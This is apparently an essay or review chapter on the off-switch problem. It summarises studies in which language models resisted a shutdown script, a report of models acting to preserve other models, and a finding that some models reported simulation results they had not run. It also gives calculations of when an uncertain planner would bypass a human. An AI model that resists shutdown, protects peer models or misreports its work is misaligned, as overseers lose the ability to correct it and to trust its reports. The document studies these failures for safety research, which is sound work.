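The best-known test is by Schlatter and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the 2026 version the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

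Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but only 2 percent of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

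Thorstad thinks these results show that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he warns against concluding much more. The results come from one study of one task, in which continuing to work did no significant harm. Under clearer instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

He also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. The user had asked for the problems to be solved, and a shutdown would prevent that. The team told three leading models that shutdown had priority and that they should allow it by continuing to request problems. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. In a control where the shutdown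 order came only after the models had finished their task, they always complied.

These results are evidence against a strong drive to survive, but a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task, like the robot sent for coffee, can still be dangerous. Clearer instructions solve the problem only when someone has foreseen the conflict between the task and shutdown.

In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what the human wants is a reason to wait because the human stops the action only when it is bad. When a script triggers shutdown at a fixed point in a task, the shutdown is unrelated to the task's value, so this argument does not show that a model with ambiguous instructions should accept it.

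Suppose a robot whose belief about U has μ = σ = 1 receives a shutdown order. Shutting down is worth 0. If the order has nothing to do with U, staying on is worth 1. If a rational human gave the order because U is negative, staying on is worth −0.525, the average value of an action she would stop. A planner that assigns probability r to the second explanation values staying on at 1 − 1.525r, so it shuts down only if r is above 66 percent. At z = μ/σ = 2, the threshold is 84 percent.

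An exact planner that was uncertain about its objective could therefore resist shutdown in this test, unless it believed that the human valued obedience itself. A more informative experiment would keep the task and instructions the same but vary the reason for the shutdown order. The model would be told in some runs that the computer needed routine maintenance, and in others that a supervisor had checked the work and found it harmful. A model that only followed instructions would comply equally often in both cases, while one that deferred for the theorem's reason would comply more often in the second.

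### Newer shutdown tests

Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models, which the researchers call peer preservation. This happened more often when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human behavior or may be generally averse to harming other agents. If a model values another model's survival and the human doesn't, their payoffs differ and the off-switch theorem no longer applies.

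*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested a very small model on written scenarios with two possible answers, one accepting shutdown and one avoiding it. The experiment measured which answer the model assigned a higher probability as the next token and involved no real shutdown. Davaripour then tried to move the model toward acceptance by changing its internal activations. This changed the answer in only two of the 96 shutdown scenarios held out for the final test, and in each of those only when the answers appeared in one of the two possible orders.

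This kind of test can measure how strongly a model prefers one answer, so it could help identify near-ties, where small errors matter most. But a preference between two written answers may not predict what the model would do as an agent, and Davaripour avoids inferring a motive from it.

Davaripour also mentions a 2026 study by Migliarini and colleagues that tests for self-preservation bias by swapping roles in decisions about replacing software. In the off-switch game, only the value to the human matters, so an exact planner should give the same answer whether it is the system facing replacement or the proposed successor, as long as the merits of the replacement stay the same.

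### Predictions that drift without new evidence

Other studies test the abilities that an off-switch calculation needs. One is consistency between the robot's present belief and the beliefs it expects to hold after hearing the human's answer. On average, they must be the same:

E[prediction after the next observation] = prediction now

When a Bayesian model extends a sequence with its own output, its predictions should not drift on average, because the output contains no new information about the source. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it to test models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 random zeros and ones and had it generate more.

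Most models passed when they generated 25 numbers, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more frequent with 100 numbers. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

A small drift in the robot's imagined approval rate could reverse an off-switch decision. At z = 2, a rational human approves 97.7 percent of actions, and an approved action is worth 2.055σ on average. Waiting is therefore worth 2.0085σ, compared with 2σ for bypassing her. If the imagined rate drifts below 97.3 percent while the robot's direct estimate of the action's value stays the same, the robot ranks bypassing higher. At z = 1, the rate would have to fall from 84.1 to 77.7 percent.

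Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly follow Bayesian updating on biased coin flips and deviate mainly because of poor priors. The cause of the deviations matters in the off-switch game because inconsistent updating can make a robot strictly prefer bypassing a rational human, which a bad prior about U can't do by itself. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, concludes that language models only partially pass these tests and notes that the order of examples can change their predictions.

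### Imitating an exact assistant

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn a user's preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the simulated user preferred. There were only 624 possible users, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the models with an assistant that updated its beliefs about the user exactly.

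The exact assistant's accuracy on new sets of flights rose from 58 percent after one round to 81 percent after five. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the interaction to 30 rounds helped much.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the models on example conversations. Some examples showed an assistant that always knew the right answer, while others showed the exact Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in early rounds.

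| Accuracy after five rounds | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian guesses were better training data than the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. The guesses show what an assistant should recommend given what it knows so far, whereas the correct answers depend on information it doesn't have yet. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

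A designer could use the same method for deference by training a model to imitate an exact planner's choices between waiting and bypassing. However, the models trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact assistant only about 80 percent of the time. For an off-switch robot, it would be important to know which choices they disagreed on. The flight task also doesn't test the decision to wait, because the user reveals the right answer after every round and the model gives up nothing to get it.

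### Reasoning, code and separate conversations

Newer models can do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on a guessing game about animals and on invented worlds in which experiments help to identify a protein. In the protein task, the prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact update. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models updated poorly, and by the end they gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did.

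With reasoning turned on, modern models came close to the exact answer in the simpler protein worlds, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent's performance. In harder worlds, where the answer had no simple formula, reasoning alone wasn't enough. The models identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the exact agent.

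This is encouraging for realistic assistance tasks, where exact updating is usually infeasible. If a language model used the same simulated values of U to evaluate both waiting and bypassing, the shared-sample guarantee would apply to its calculation. But it would have to supply its own prior over what the human wants and its own model of how she responds, whereas the protein task provides both.

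Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, an agent that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule showed an inconsistency in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

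An agent that evaluates waiting in one conversation and bypassing in another could therefore rely on different beliefs and lose the protection that a shared belief provides. Keeping both evaluations in one conversation would probably help, but even a 10 percent rate of inconsistency could still reverse the agent's choice when the margin between the options is small.

The accuracy measure in the protein task can also hide errors that matter for deference. Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose the exact probability that an action is harmful is 2.3 percent, but the model puts it at 1 percent. The divergence is only about 0.006, yet for a given size of harm, the model underestimates the margin by more than half. If asking has a downside, the model may act without asking the human when an exact planner would wait.

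### Asking when the answer is worth its cost

Studies of when to ask clarifying questions are closer to the choice between waiting and bypassing. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model list what the user might want and assign each possibility a probability. The model then simulates the user's answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

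Dong and colleagues compared this method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a chosen threshold. The tasks included guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task and the penalty for each question.

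Confidence thresholds work poorly when the stakes vary. At z = 2 under a normal belief, the robot is 97.7 percent sure that the action is good, and the margin is 0.0085σ. In the earlier example with a 1 percent chance of a large loss, it is 99 percent sure, but the margin is 0.07σ. If asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.02σ, an exact planner asks only in the second case. A robot that asks whenever it is less than 98 percent sure asks only in the first.

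*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats clarification as an assistance game. Its method, REVOIR, also compares the calculated value of asking with the value of acting. On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

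REVOIR acts if the two values are tied, and sampling makes ties likely when harm is rare. With ten independent samples of U at z = 2, there is a 79 percent chance that none is negative. In that case, a planner with this rule would act even if asking carried no penalty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version of a question-answering task in which users could correct the assistant afterwards. REVOIR often calculated that asking first was no better than answering and accepting a correction. This is correct when a correction undoes the damage. If a share f of the harm has happened by the time a rational human intervenes, asking first is better by f times the original margin. With f = 0.1 at z = 2, the advantage is only 0.00085σ. For an irreversible action, f is 1, so the advantage equals the full margin.

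Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt their questions well in these experiments, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning might resolve some ambiguities, or it might make a model overconfident in one interpretation. Counting questions can't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter would have to compare each decision with the calculated value of asking. The experimenter would also have to check that calculation against a task with an exact solution, because in both studies a language model supplies the possible intentions and the simulated answers.

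Models can also choose poor questions when they do ask. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found that an untrained Llama 3.1 70B chose the most informative question 30 percent of the time in a task to identify a hidden circuit and 0.2 percent of the time in a task about film preferences. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the most informative question isn't always the most useful, since an answer can reduce uncertainty without improving the final choice.

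None of these clarification studies gives the user an off switch. The assistant makes the final choice after hearing the answer, so a model that asks good questions might still ignore a refusal. The studies can test whether a model recognizes when human input is valuable, but not whether it would defer to that input over its own judgment.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the human has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks. Suppose a group of robots faces actions with the same σ and with z spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the human has time to judge a tenth of them. The best use of her time is to judge the actions with the largest margins, which are those with z below 0.4. Even with exact planning,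 the robots would then act alone whenever they were more than about 66 percent sure that an action was good.
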